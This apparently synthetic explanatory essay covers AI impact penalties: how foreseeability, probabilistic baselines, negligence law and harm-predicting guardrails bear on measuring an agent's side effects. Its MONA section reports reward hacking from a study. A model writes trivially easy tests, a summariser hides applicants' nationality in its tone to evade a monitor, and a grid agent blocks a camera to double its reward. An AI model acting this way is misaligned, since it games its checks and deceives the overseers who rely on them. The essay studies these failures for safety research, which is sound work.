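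Nobody has to measure the variables, because the agent only estimates their probabilities, and the definitions don't need to be careful either. A designer could define the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as the signal on a particular wire, whatever that signal means. But the list must leave out anything tied too closely to X. The AI's own electricity use would immediately reveal X, but the whole county's use could go on the list if the AI's share is too small to detect against the noise.

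If an agent in this scheme cannot predict a variable, its two probabilities for that variable will tend to be close together. Armstrong and Levinstein expect this to help separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

An act can settle an outcome without changing its probability much. In a puzzle about parity, a hurricane forms if and only if a list of bits, each 0 or 1, contains an even number of ones. Flipping any single bit therefore always changes whether the hurricane forms. The agent controls one bit and cannot see the other k, each of which is independently 1 with probability p.

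We can find the change in probability by replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1. The product of these numbers is +1 when the count of ones is even and −1 when it is odd. Each unseen bit averages 1 − 2p, so the product of all k of them averages (1 − 2p)^k. Flipping the agent's bit reverses the sign of the product, which changes the probability of a hurricane by (1 − 2p)^k.

| Chance that each unseen bit is 1 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
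|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| p = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| p = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.1, the agent is 90% sure of each unseen bit, but 20 such bits reduce its predictable influence to about 1%. At p = 0.5, a single unseen bit removes that influence completely. The agent in the top row has nearly perfect information and would be assigned almost the full impact.

Real weather is not a parity, but it also depends on a great many small things at once. The argument fails for effects that don't pass through a chaotic system. If the water agent reports a cracked valve, the council may close a road, and the agent can predict that even if it knows nothing about the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the mere news that an AI had done something might spread and influence economic policy or the development of AI. If the agent can foresee such effects from anything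 it does, there may be no weight at which it acts safely.

They suggest exempting the effects that the designers want. A random generator sends a message if the AI doesn't come on, so the agent's message, O, is possible either way. The penalty R then compares P(V | X, O) with P(V | ¬X, O). It covers everything the agent does except the content of the message, which can still be dangerous.

### Ten deaths that nobody can trace

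Arbital's worry about poisons with unknown victims applies to some ways of measuring the difference between two distributions but not to others.

Suppose an agent releases a chemical that gives each of a million people an additional 1 in 100,000 risk of death. About 8,000 of them would have died that year anyway, with a standard deviation of 89 if the deaths are independent. The release raises the expected number of deaths by 10. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the results for an agent certain to kill one particular person.

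| Measure of difference | Poison | One certain killing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any one person's probability of dying | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| Largest change in the probability of any exact death toll | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Total variation distance between the death tolls | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Sum of the changes in each person's probability of dying | 10 | 1 |
| Change in the expected death toll | 10 | 1 |

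Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over every possible death toll. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

A measure based on the largest change in any one person's odds of dying wrongly rates the single killing about 100,000 times as high as a poisoning that kills ten people on average. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, with the yearly death toll as its only variable, correctly rates the poisoning higher, but its penalty of 0.0003 would hardly affect the agent's choice.

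Total variation does better, at 4.5%, but it depends on how much the toll varies for other reasons. Influenza and heatwaves make real death tolls vary more than this model assumes. With a standard deviation of 200, the distance would drop to about 2%, although the poison would kill just as many people.

Total variation also barely distinguishes between large effects. An act that killed 500 of the million people would score 0.995, and one that killed 500,000 would score 1. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula can't exceed 1 either, because two probabilities can't differ by more than that. This conflicts with their requirement that R have no upper limit, so that greater damage always receives a larger penalty.

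The last two measures in the table both count all ten deaths, but they treat offsetting differently. Arbital describes an agent that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the yearly death toll unchanged. The change in the expected toll is zero. Adding up the size of the change for each person, so that increases and decreases don't cancel, would count both the people it cured and the people it killed toward its impact.

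Adding up so many small changes also adds up small errors. If the agent's model is wrong by 1 in 100,000 about each of a million people, a harmless act can get the same score as the poison. Using the expected total avoids much of this problem if the errors are as likely to be too high as too low.

Another option is the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. It treats each distribution as a heap of sand and measures the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one heap into the other. For the poison, the distance is 10 deaths. Unlike a comparison of averages, it also responds to a change in risk. Replacing a certainty of ten fouled water supplies with a 10% chance of a hundred moves 90% of the sand by 10 and the rest by 90, for a distance of 18. For the nudged logistic map, the distance is close to 0 because the distribution after 50 steps is the same with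 or without the nudge.

A version of Armstrong and Levinstein's measure would also catch the poison. It takes a large collection of utility functions, which score outcomes differently, and finds the largest difference that X makes to the expected value of any of them. If one of the functions counts deaths, the difference is at least 10. Their formula also takes the maximum over sets of known facts, so chaotic effects could again make a trivial action count as high impact. In the parity puzzle, the agent's bit determines the outcome for anyone who knows all the other bits. The designer would have to exclude such detailed facts from the sets.

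In one form of their test, an ideal reasoner examines a growing random sample of later evidence to judge whether the agent was ever on. It stops when one answer makes the sample more than ten times as likely as the other, in expectation. The poison would do well on this test if the death toll were the only evidence, since the expected ratio there is about 1.01, but traces of the chemical might reveal the agent. The formula also needs correcting before it is subtracted, because R is the share of the evidence that the reasoner needs, so a better-hidden agent gets a larger penalty.

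A measure must add up harm and preserve its magnitude to detect harm spread thinly over many people. Expected totals, sums over individuals and the earth mover's distance all do this, as long as the variables include deaths. An agent can predict that there will be about ten victims without being able to identify any of them.

### The breakfast again

In the election-day breakfast example, Armstrong and Levinstein's formula gives the low impact they wanted as long as nobody can tell which food favours which candidate, because Alice then has the same chance of winning whichever food the agent serves.

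Filan's version of the case removes the uncertainty. Without the agent, a voter called Charlie would eat apricots and vote for Alice. He prefers biscuits, and if he gets them he will vote for Bob, who will win by that one vote. An agent that knows all this and serves biscuits raises Bob's chance of winning from 0 to 1, so R is at its maximum.

Filan thinks Armstrong and Levinstein want biscuits even here, because the vote was so close. He isn't sure he agrees. An agent allowed to settle any number of close calls could have a lot of control over how the world turns out. For example, if it raised its side's chance of winning from 50% to 60% in each of 100 close elections, that side could expect to win ten more of them.

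In another version, the agent chooses between a normal breakfast and a superb one that only they know how to cook, and the superb one would change the result. Filan leans towards the normal breakfast, and he thinks this supports serving apricots in the original case.

Krakovna told AXRP that an agent has a reason to use butterfly effects to get what it wants if they aren't penalised, but that penalising them creates other strange incentives. On balance, she would rather agents didn't cause them, even when the results are good, because they make an agent's behaviour hard to understand. Someone who asked why Charlie got apricots when he wanted biscuits would not guess that an election was the reason. She suggested that rewarding agents for behaving in ways people can understand might reduce the problem, but said the field has no good definition of a butterfly effect.

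A penalty may only need to depend on whether the agent could predict the result. If a cook has no idea how breakfast affects the vote, the closeness of the election is a good reason not to penalize the cook. It is a much weaker reason if the cook knows, because other small events would have pushed the result in either direction, while the cook can choose the direction.

### Measuring options instead of outcomes

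The two best-known penalties in experiments don't compare outcomes directly. They compare what the agent could still do afterwards. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and others proposed, gives the agent a list of n extra goals and calculates

R = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

where s is the state after the agent's act, s′ is the baseline state, and Vᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i from each of them. Lindner and colleagues treat this as one case of a general formula in which the goals can have different weights. Because of the absolute value, the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

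Relative reachability, which Krakovna and others proposed, counts only losses:

R = (1/n) Σ max(0, reachᵢ(s′) − reachᵢ(s))

Here i runs over the possible states of the world. The reach of a state is γ^m, where m is the number of steps the agent would need to get there and γ is a number slightly below 1. A state the agent can never get to has a reach of 0. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a state with an intact vase is two steps away, so its reach is 0.81. If the agent breaks the vase and repairs would take 20 steps, the reach drops to 0.12 and the state adds 0.69 to the sum. If nobody can repair the vase, the state adds the full 0.81.

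Krakovna tested the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays stuck. An agent with no penalty took that route. So did an agent penalized for being unable to return to the starting state, because both ways of moving the box make a return impossible. The agents with the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties pushed the box somewhere they could still move it.

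Both formulas leave open which of the three standards they follow. The state s is the one the agent has actually reached, so the formulas count actual consequences up to that moment. But how well the agent could do from there is a prediction. If the agent uses values it has learned itself, that part is foreseen impact, and if the designers take the values from a separate simulator, it is foreseeable impact. All three standards give the same figure in a small deterministic world with an exact simulator, so success there doesn't show how the penalties would work in a chaotic environment.

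The prediction can also describe something that nobody expects to happen. To include delayed effects, Turner's method simulates what would happen if the agent took one action and then did nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing in such a simulation. They would prefer to simulate what the agent intends to do next.

Measuring impact by the agent's options helps with some chaotic effects. A hurricane that moves from one stretch of empty ocean to another leaves the agent about as able to do its next job as before. But the states still have to be defined coarsely, because if reaching a state meant returning every molecule of air to its old position, almost every act would make the baseline's states unreachable.

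Diffuse harm is a bigger problem, because ten extra deaths in a population of a million would hardly affect an agent's ability to cross a room or fold laundry. Attainable utility preservation would count those deaths only if one of its goals was to keep people alive. If that were one goal in a thousand, they would add just 0.01 to R.

### Estimating the difference from simulations

Both penalties usually compare the agent's state with a single baseline state. Lindner and colleagues called for a baseline made of probabilities, an idea they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein. The penalty would average over every disturbance the agent didn't cause, then compare the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline actions. They expected this to remove the pressure towards inaction. As of 2021, they knew of no penalty that worked this way.

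In principle, one can calculate an act's impact simply by running a simulator many times with the act and many times without it, then comparing the results. But the results are noisy, so a precise estimate can take many runs. In the poison example, simulated death tolls have a standard deviation of 89, so it takes about 640 runs of each kind to reduce the standard error of the difference to 5 deaths, half the size of the effect.

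Pairing the runs takes far less computation. If both runs of a pair use the same random numbers, the same 8,000 or so people die in each, and the difference between the death tolls is the number of people the poison killed. A single pair will typically give a figure between 7 and 13.

Pairing brings back the comparison of single histories, so the designer has to average the differences before discarding their signs. In the logistic map, the nudged run ends above the other about as often as below it. With 10,000 pairs, the average signed difference will usually be within 0.01 of zero, while the average absolute difference will still be 0.41.

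Sampling errors also affect penalties based on the largest difference found. With 10,000 separate runs of each kind, the estimated change in the probability of an even-odds event has a standard error of about 0.007. Among a million such events with independent errors, the largest false change would be around 0.035, even for an agent that did nothing.

Comparing probabilities has a weakness that comparing single histories doesn't, which Krakovna illustrated on the AXRP podcast with a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating some sushi. If the person comes, the agent shouldn't take the sushi away, and if nobody comes, the agent shouldn't destroy it. She therefore wants to compare what the agent does with what would have happened on that particular occasion.

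Suppose the agent hides the sushi whenever the person comes and destroys it on one in nine of the other days. The sushi disappears on 10% of days, just as often as it would without the agent, so a comparison of probabilities gives R = 0. Yet the agent has changed what happened on 20% of days. Krakovna's solution was to use the same random numbers in both runs, but she wasn't satisfied with it because the real world has no such numbers. Adding the person's visit to the list of variables would also reveal this agent's effect, since hungry visitors would find no sushi, but the designer would have to think of the visit beforehand.

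## Choosing the model that decides what was foreseeable

An effect is foreseeable only to some predictor, so "foreseeable impact" has no definite value until somebody specifies the reference model. That means fixing at least four settings:

- the evidence the model may use, and the date after which it may learn nothing new
- the computing effort it may spend
- the time horizon, or how far ahead it looks
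- the level of description, or which variables it reports and how finely

The example of flushing the water main shows how much these settings matter. With u = 10 and μ = 1, the engineer's figure of 20 households gave flushing a score of −10, so the agent left the pipe alone. Suppose the model behind that figure used the pipe's readings, ran a full simulation, covered one week ahead and counted every household with cloudy water. The table changes one setting at a time, using invented figures.

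| Change to the reference model | Households expected after a flush | Households expected without one | R | U at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 | −10 |
| Leave out the pipe's readings | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Replace the full simulation with a quick estimate | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Look a year ahead | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Count only water that is unsafe to drink | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Any one of the changes alone makes the agent flush the pipe. Looking further ahead lowers the penalty here because sediment left in the pipe would probably foul some water within the year anyway. An engineer could defend the settings in any row, so someone choosing them after an accident could pick the ones that give the verdict they want. Designers should write down the settings before the agent acts.

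More computing effort can't always make up for missing evidence. In the logistic map, a starting value known to four decimal places allows a forecast of only about 13 steps, however fast the computer is. With software, the limit is often computation instead. Everything needed to predict what a script will do may be on the disk, but the predictor might have to run the script to find out.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

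Judges have faced similar questions in negligence cases, where people may have to pay for harm caused by their carelessness. In *Re Polemis* (1921), workers shifting cargo knocked a plank into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that the workers could have expected a falling plank to do some damage, but not to start a fire. The English Court of Appeal used foreseeability only to decide whether the act was careless. It made the ship's charterers, who were responsible for the workers, pay for the whole loss because the fire followed directly from that act.

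New York's highest court took a narrower view in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train dislodged his parcel, which was wrapped in newspaper and gave no sign that it held fireworks. The fireworks exploded, and heavy scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing well down the platform. She lost four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo held that the guards owed her no duty of care over the parcel because they had no reason to foresee danger to someone standing where she was. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that where to cut off liability for the consequences is a matter of practical policy.

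Cardozo's test requires only that the victim belong to a group visibly at risk, not that anyone foresee the victim by name. An agent that poisons a town's air could not defend itself under this test by saying it didn't know who would die.

The next two cases came from one fire. In 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and burned the wharf and two ships.

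The wharf's owners sued first. The trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water, although they could have foreseen that it would foul the slipways. In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961), the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, rejected the *Polemis* rule and held that a defendant pays only for a foreseeable kind of damage. The owners lost because fire is a different kind of damage from fouling.

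The owners of the two ships then brought their own case and won, in a decision reported in 1967 as *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. This time the evidence was that a competent ship's engineer would have thought a fire possible but very unlikely. Lord Reid held that a reasonable person doesn't ignore even a small risk if it is easy to remove, and the crew only had to stop the spill. He suggested that the first court had heard different evidence because the wharf's owners had let their own men go on welding near the oil, so they could hardly argue that anyone should have foreseen a fire.

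An impact penalty can treat small risks the same way without a separate rule. Suppose that closing a valve first lowers the water agent's task score by 0.01 and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of fouling the water of 100 households. R falls by 0.1, so the agent closes the valve whenever μ is above 0.1.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) concerned how specifically to describe a harm when asking whether it was foreseeable. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a canvas shelter with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside and it fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, badly burning one of the boys. The House of Lords ruled for him because the workers could have foreseen that a child might get burned by a lamp, even though they could not have foreseen the explosion.

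Whether harm counts as foreseeable can depend on how broadly a court describes it. In *Doughty v Turner*, a worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The cover reacted chemically, causing an eruption that burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as different from a splash, which would have been foreseeable, and the man lost his case. If the judges had described both dangers as "burns from hot liquid", he might have won. The same problem arises if a reference model has separate variables for "burns from a splash" and "burns from an eruption".

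The law has no exact equivalent of computing effort. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, hold professionals to the ordinary standard of their profession and make allowances for people acting in an emergency. They are stricter about the date of the evidence. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. Doctors knew of this danger by the time of the trial, but the court judged the hospital by what they had known in 1947, when the operations took place.

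Two rules from these cases suit a reference model. Its variables should record kinds of harm, not the exact way each harm comes about, and it should keep small probabilities instead of rounding them to zero. But courts don't calculate an expected amount of damage. Once a foreseeable kind of harm has occurred, an English court will usually make the defendant pay for all of it, even if the victim's poor health made it much worse than anyone expected. A defendant whose careless flush fouled the water would pay for the harm to all 100 households, and would pay nothing if the water stayed clean, although the foreseeable impact would be 20 in both cases.

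### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses "reasonably foreseeable" many times but never defines it. The Act does define "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This definition still leaves open what behaviour counts as reasonably foreseeable.

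The Act's risk management rules require providers of high-risk systems to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Providers must also assess risks that may arise from foreseeable misuse, and any others that monitoring reveals once the system is on the market. These duties cover only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information.

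The Act specifies the level of description more fully than the other three settings, because it names the interests to protect. It also lets the evidence grow over time. It doesn't give a number for computing effort or the time horizon, or name a predictor. The Act applies to a company assessing a product, so someone who wants an agent to calculate R before every action will have to supply most of the specification.

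### A deliberately weak model

Krakovna suggested in 2019 that designers could measure impact with a weak world model that misses butterfly effects, as people's models do. A person can tell a world where one child was born from a world where a different child was, but can't predict which of the two will result from taking another route to work. An impact measure that used such a reference model would penalize the water agent for foul water but not for changing next year's weather.

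This is compatible with Lindner and colleagues' warning against weakening an agent's predictions, as long as the agent plans with a strong model and the designers calculate its penalty with a weak one. But Lindner and colleagues also think a very accurate predictor needs an intelligent impact penalty, and a weak model may not be intelligent enough.

Krakovna offered no experiment to support the suggestion. One way to build a weak model would be to train it on the forecasts of competent engineers instead of on what happened, but it would also learn their mistakes. The crew in *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* had a weak model in this sense, and it failed to predict a fire. A useful weak model would have to predict the weather poorly but chemistry well, and it isn't clear how to train one to do both.

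### An ideal reasoner

The ideal reasoner imagined by Armstrong and Levinstein is at the other extreme. If P is the probability that this reasoner would assign and P′ is the agent's own limited estimate, the simplest form of the penalty is

R = E′( | P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b) | )

As before, X means that the AI turned on. The background information b describes the world before that moment, and g is the state of the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years on. E′ is an average based on the agent's own estimates.

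Unlimited computing power doesn't make every butterfly effect foreseeable, because the ideal reasoner still has only b to work from. If b describes the weather only as accurately as ordinary instruments measure it, even P can't predict which hurricanes will form in 50 years, though it may be able to if b includes the position of every molecule. The designer therefore has to choose b carefully, even though the formula seems to leave the difficult part to the reasoner.

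The main weakness is that nobody can run P, so an auditor has nothing to check the agent's estimate against.

The agent might also change P′ by modifying itself. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the argument that this wouldn't matter because an agent committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too. They want an abstract definition of P′, because if the designers define it as the output of a certain box, the agent can alter the box. Even with a good definition, a change in how the agent processes information before passing it to P′ might change R.

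### The overseer's foresight

The people supervising an agent can also do the forecasting. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind as a way to train agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things and learns to repeat what earns a reward. Such agents often earn the reward in ways their designers would not have wanted, which is called reward hacking. Reward hacking is especially hard to spot when an early step that looks harmless sets up a later one.

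Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what follows from it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each step only for its immediate result plus the overseer's approval:

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step helps with the rest of the task. Later rewards don't count towards the current step, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that would only raise its reward several steps later. It can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps.

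MONA uses foreseeable consequences instead of actual ones, with the overseer as the reference model, though it isn't an impact penalty. It also applies that standard to benefits. An agent with an ordinary task score and a penalty on foreseeable impact can still gain from effects that the reference model misses, but a MONA agent isn't rewarded for them.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, giving both the same rewards at each step. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored well even though its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model scored lower but wrote better code.

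In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide this information in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English woman than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

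The third setting was a grid world in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in to collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't. The researchers also added random errors to the overseer's forecasts. When the errors were large, the MONA agent had to plan a few steps ahead itself to do well, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which it did the job without cheating.

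How the overseer arrives at the forecast turned out to matter a great deal. In another version of the loan experiment, the approval came from passing the summary to a fixed copy of the decision model and seeing how well its decision turned out. The hidden signals came back, because the summariser learned to influence the fixed model through its tone. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer and not on its results. They rank six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

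1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves steps that would help her.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step is, assuming that the agent carries on. The main experiments used this.
3. The overseer delegates the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the result.
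5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The ranking shows why a better forecaster isn't always a safer one. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it scored well.

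MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step, and the agent still has a reason to make its plans look better to the overseer than they are. MONA also gives up good strategies that people can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They meant MONA for much more capable systems than those of early 2025, and didn't recommend it for the systems of that time.

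### Simulated hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about outcomes. It studies chatbots that give advice, which companies often train on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation. Such a rating is partly a forecast of how well the advice will work out, and the chatbot can influence that forecast. For example, a shopper who wants an 8K television may be delighted when the chatbot says one is in stock, then find on delivery that it isn't 8K.

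In RLHS, or "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", the evaluator rates the chatbot after the result of its advice has been simulated. A simulated shopper reads the advice and decides what to buy, and a world model then simulates the result. The world model's errors may make training less accurate, but the chatbot can't increase them by making false claims, because the world model doesn't use the conversation to determine what the product is really like.

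Liang and colleagues trained two small Llama models in this way, using a larger one as both the shopper and the world model. Each task had 10,000 training examples. They scored a purchase at −1 if it failed to meet the shopper's requirement, and otherwise as the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $600 would score 0.75, and one who bought nothing would score 0. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero.

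They then ran a study with 200 people and measured satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with simulated hindsight.

| | Immediate ratings | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
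| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Farquhar and colleagues consider RLHS risky for very capable systems. Liang and colleagues try to stop the AI from misleading the person who makes the forecast, whereas Farquhar and colleagues try to stop it from steering the events that produce the outcome. The simulated shopper in RLHS is a fixed model that reads the chatbot's words, much like the fixed decision model in the loan experiment, so a more capable chatbot might learn to manipulate it. There was no sign of this in the human study, but the shopping tasks were short and simple.

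To use simulated hindsight for an impact penalty, a designer would have the simulator predict side effects as well as the user's satisfaction. The penalty would then depend on how far ahead the model simulates and what it includes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture complicated, multi-stage events, whose side effects are the hardest to foresee.

### A separate predictor of harm

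Another possibility is a second AI system that only estimates the chance of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a predictor could stay cautious when it is unsure how the world works. The predictor would consider many theories, update the probability of each as evidence comes in, and rely on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

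Suppose that the predictor has three theories about the water main:

| Theory | Probability, given the readings | Chance that a flush fouls the water |
|---|---|---|
| The sediment is packed hard | 70% | 2% |
| The sediment is loose | 25% | 20% |
| The pipe's lining has cracked | 5% | 90% |

The weighted average is 10.9%, but this could be far too low if the lining has cracked. The cautious rule takes the theories in order from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those before it, then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories kept. With α at 0.3, it keeps only the first theory and gives 2%. With α at 0.1, it also keeps the second and gives 20%, and at 0.01 it keeps all three and gives 90%. For the same 100 households and readings, R could therefore be 2, 20 or 90, depending on α.

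If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the rule guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the estimate never falls below the chance of harm under the true theory. If a designer wants to be 95% sure and the true theory started at 10%, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. An α that small would give the figure of 90%, and the agent would probably never flush the pipe.

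Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if it paid out too much. An agent had up to 25 turns per game, and a guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a limit. Across 10,000 games per setting, a very small α led to few explosions but very little reward, because the guardrail blocked almost everything. With a large α, the guardrail let most actions through and explosions were frequent. It also usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

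Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities didn't make the agent safe when the limit was a 10% risk per action. Twenty-five actions at 10% risk each have a 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%, chance of causing at least one explosion. A limit on each action therefore doesn't limit the total risk, so the designer also has to decide how many actions the forecast covers.

Using this approach outside a toy problem would require calculations over an enormous number of theories, which must include the true one or something close to it. A neural network could approximate the calculations, but an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit the network's errors.

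Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a larger system of this kind, which they call Scientist AI. They would train it to explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but not to pursue goals. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and block the action if the risk was above a limit people had set. Its forecasts could influence events, as a published election forecast can. To avoid this, it could answer as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. The paper is a research plan, so it gives no measurements of how well such a system would predict harm.

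*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a more precise rule for the guardrail and applies it to the predictor's own answers. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of harm, too far above what they would be if it stayed silent. Silence is thus the rule's baseline, similar to the baseline in an impact penalty. A rise from 2% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 12, and so does a rise from 1 in a million to 12 in a million. The rule treats these as nearly equal, although the first would add 18 foul supplies per 100 households and the second about 0.001. This makes it very sensitive to small risks, which is reasonable for catastrophes but less so for cloudy water. The limit needs a separate analysis where staying silent is itself risky.

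### Forecasts for agents that use computers

Developers have begun to add predictors to agents that click, type and run commands. *SafePred* (2026) describes one that predicts the short- and long-term risks of an action before the agent takes it. An analysis of its failures found that such a guardrail is limited by the quality of its reasoning and of the safety policy it works from.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such forecasts are. It gave seven language models records of earlier runs and asked whether a given action, or one of the next few, would break a safety rule. The forecasts went up to six actions ahead for office-style digital tasks and up to three for simulated household tasks. Besides this horizon, the study varied the evidence, by changing how much the models knew about the safety rules,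 and the computing effort, by having them predict the future either directly or one step at a time.

The models often had fairly high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions, and they did worse at longer horizons. Accuracy can be misleading here because most actions are safe. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and a model catches 20 of them with no false alarms. It is right 97% of the time but misses 60% of the risky actions. The models also had trouble identifying which rule an action would break, and a reference model has to get that right if different harms carry different penalties.

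In a second experiment, agents worked without forecasts, with forecasts as advice, or with a guardrail that blocked any action forecast to have a bad outcome. The table gives the results for the digital tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety, no forecast | Safety, advice | Safety, blocking | Completion, no forecast | Completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
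| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking improved safety for all four agents, but advice made two of them less safe. In the household tasks, blocking raised the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM. It also made the agents process about six times as much text in the digital tasks and three times as much in the household ones. An agent that had to calculate R in this way before every action would face a similar increase.

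Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the safety gains remained when they deliberately corrupted the forecasts. The agents may have benefited partly from having to stop and reconsider, whatever the forecast was. Better behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an agent's reference model predicts well, and designers need to test the forecasts separately. Good forecasts for single actions weren't enough either, because agents still broke safety rules later in the task when the researchers checked predictions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment.

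## When the agent predicts more than the reference model

A reference model treats whatever it can't predict as noise, and an agent that predicts better may be able to use that noise to control what happens. In the parity puzzle, an even number of ones brings a hurricane. Suppose that, besides the agent's own bit, there are 20 bits the reference model can't see, each with a 10% chance of being 1. Under the reference model, flipping the agent's bit changes the probability of a hurricane by only about 0.01. But an agent that has seen all 20 can choose whether there will be a hurricane by setting its own bit.

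Suppose a hurricane would damage 1,000 homes, and the agent foresees that one will form if it flips its bit from 0 to 1 and that none will form otherwise. The foreseen impact of the flip is then 1,000 homes. The reference model puts the chance of a hurricane at 50.6% without the flip and 49.4% with it, so the foreseeable impact is about 12 homes. The reference model also gets the direction of the effect wrong, since it predicts that the flip makes a hurricane slightly less likely.

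Designers might create such a gap on purpose. Krakovna suggested a weak reference model because it would ignore accidental butterfly effects. But in the same 2019 discussion she warned that AI systems, unlike people, would be able to cause butterfly effects deliberately. Filan agreed, and thought his Chaotic Hurricanes case illustrated the point.

### Steering simulated storms

Weather is chaotic, so small disturbances can grow and make it hard to forecast. That growth may also make weather possible to control, because someone who knows where to place a disturbance can get a large effect from a small change. Several groups have recently tested this on simulated storms. None of their studies involved an AI agent with its own goals or tried to change real weather.

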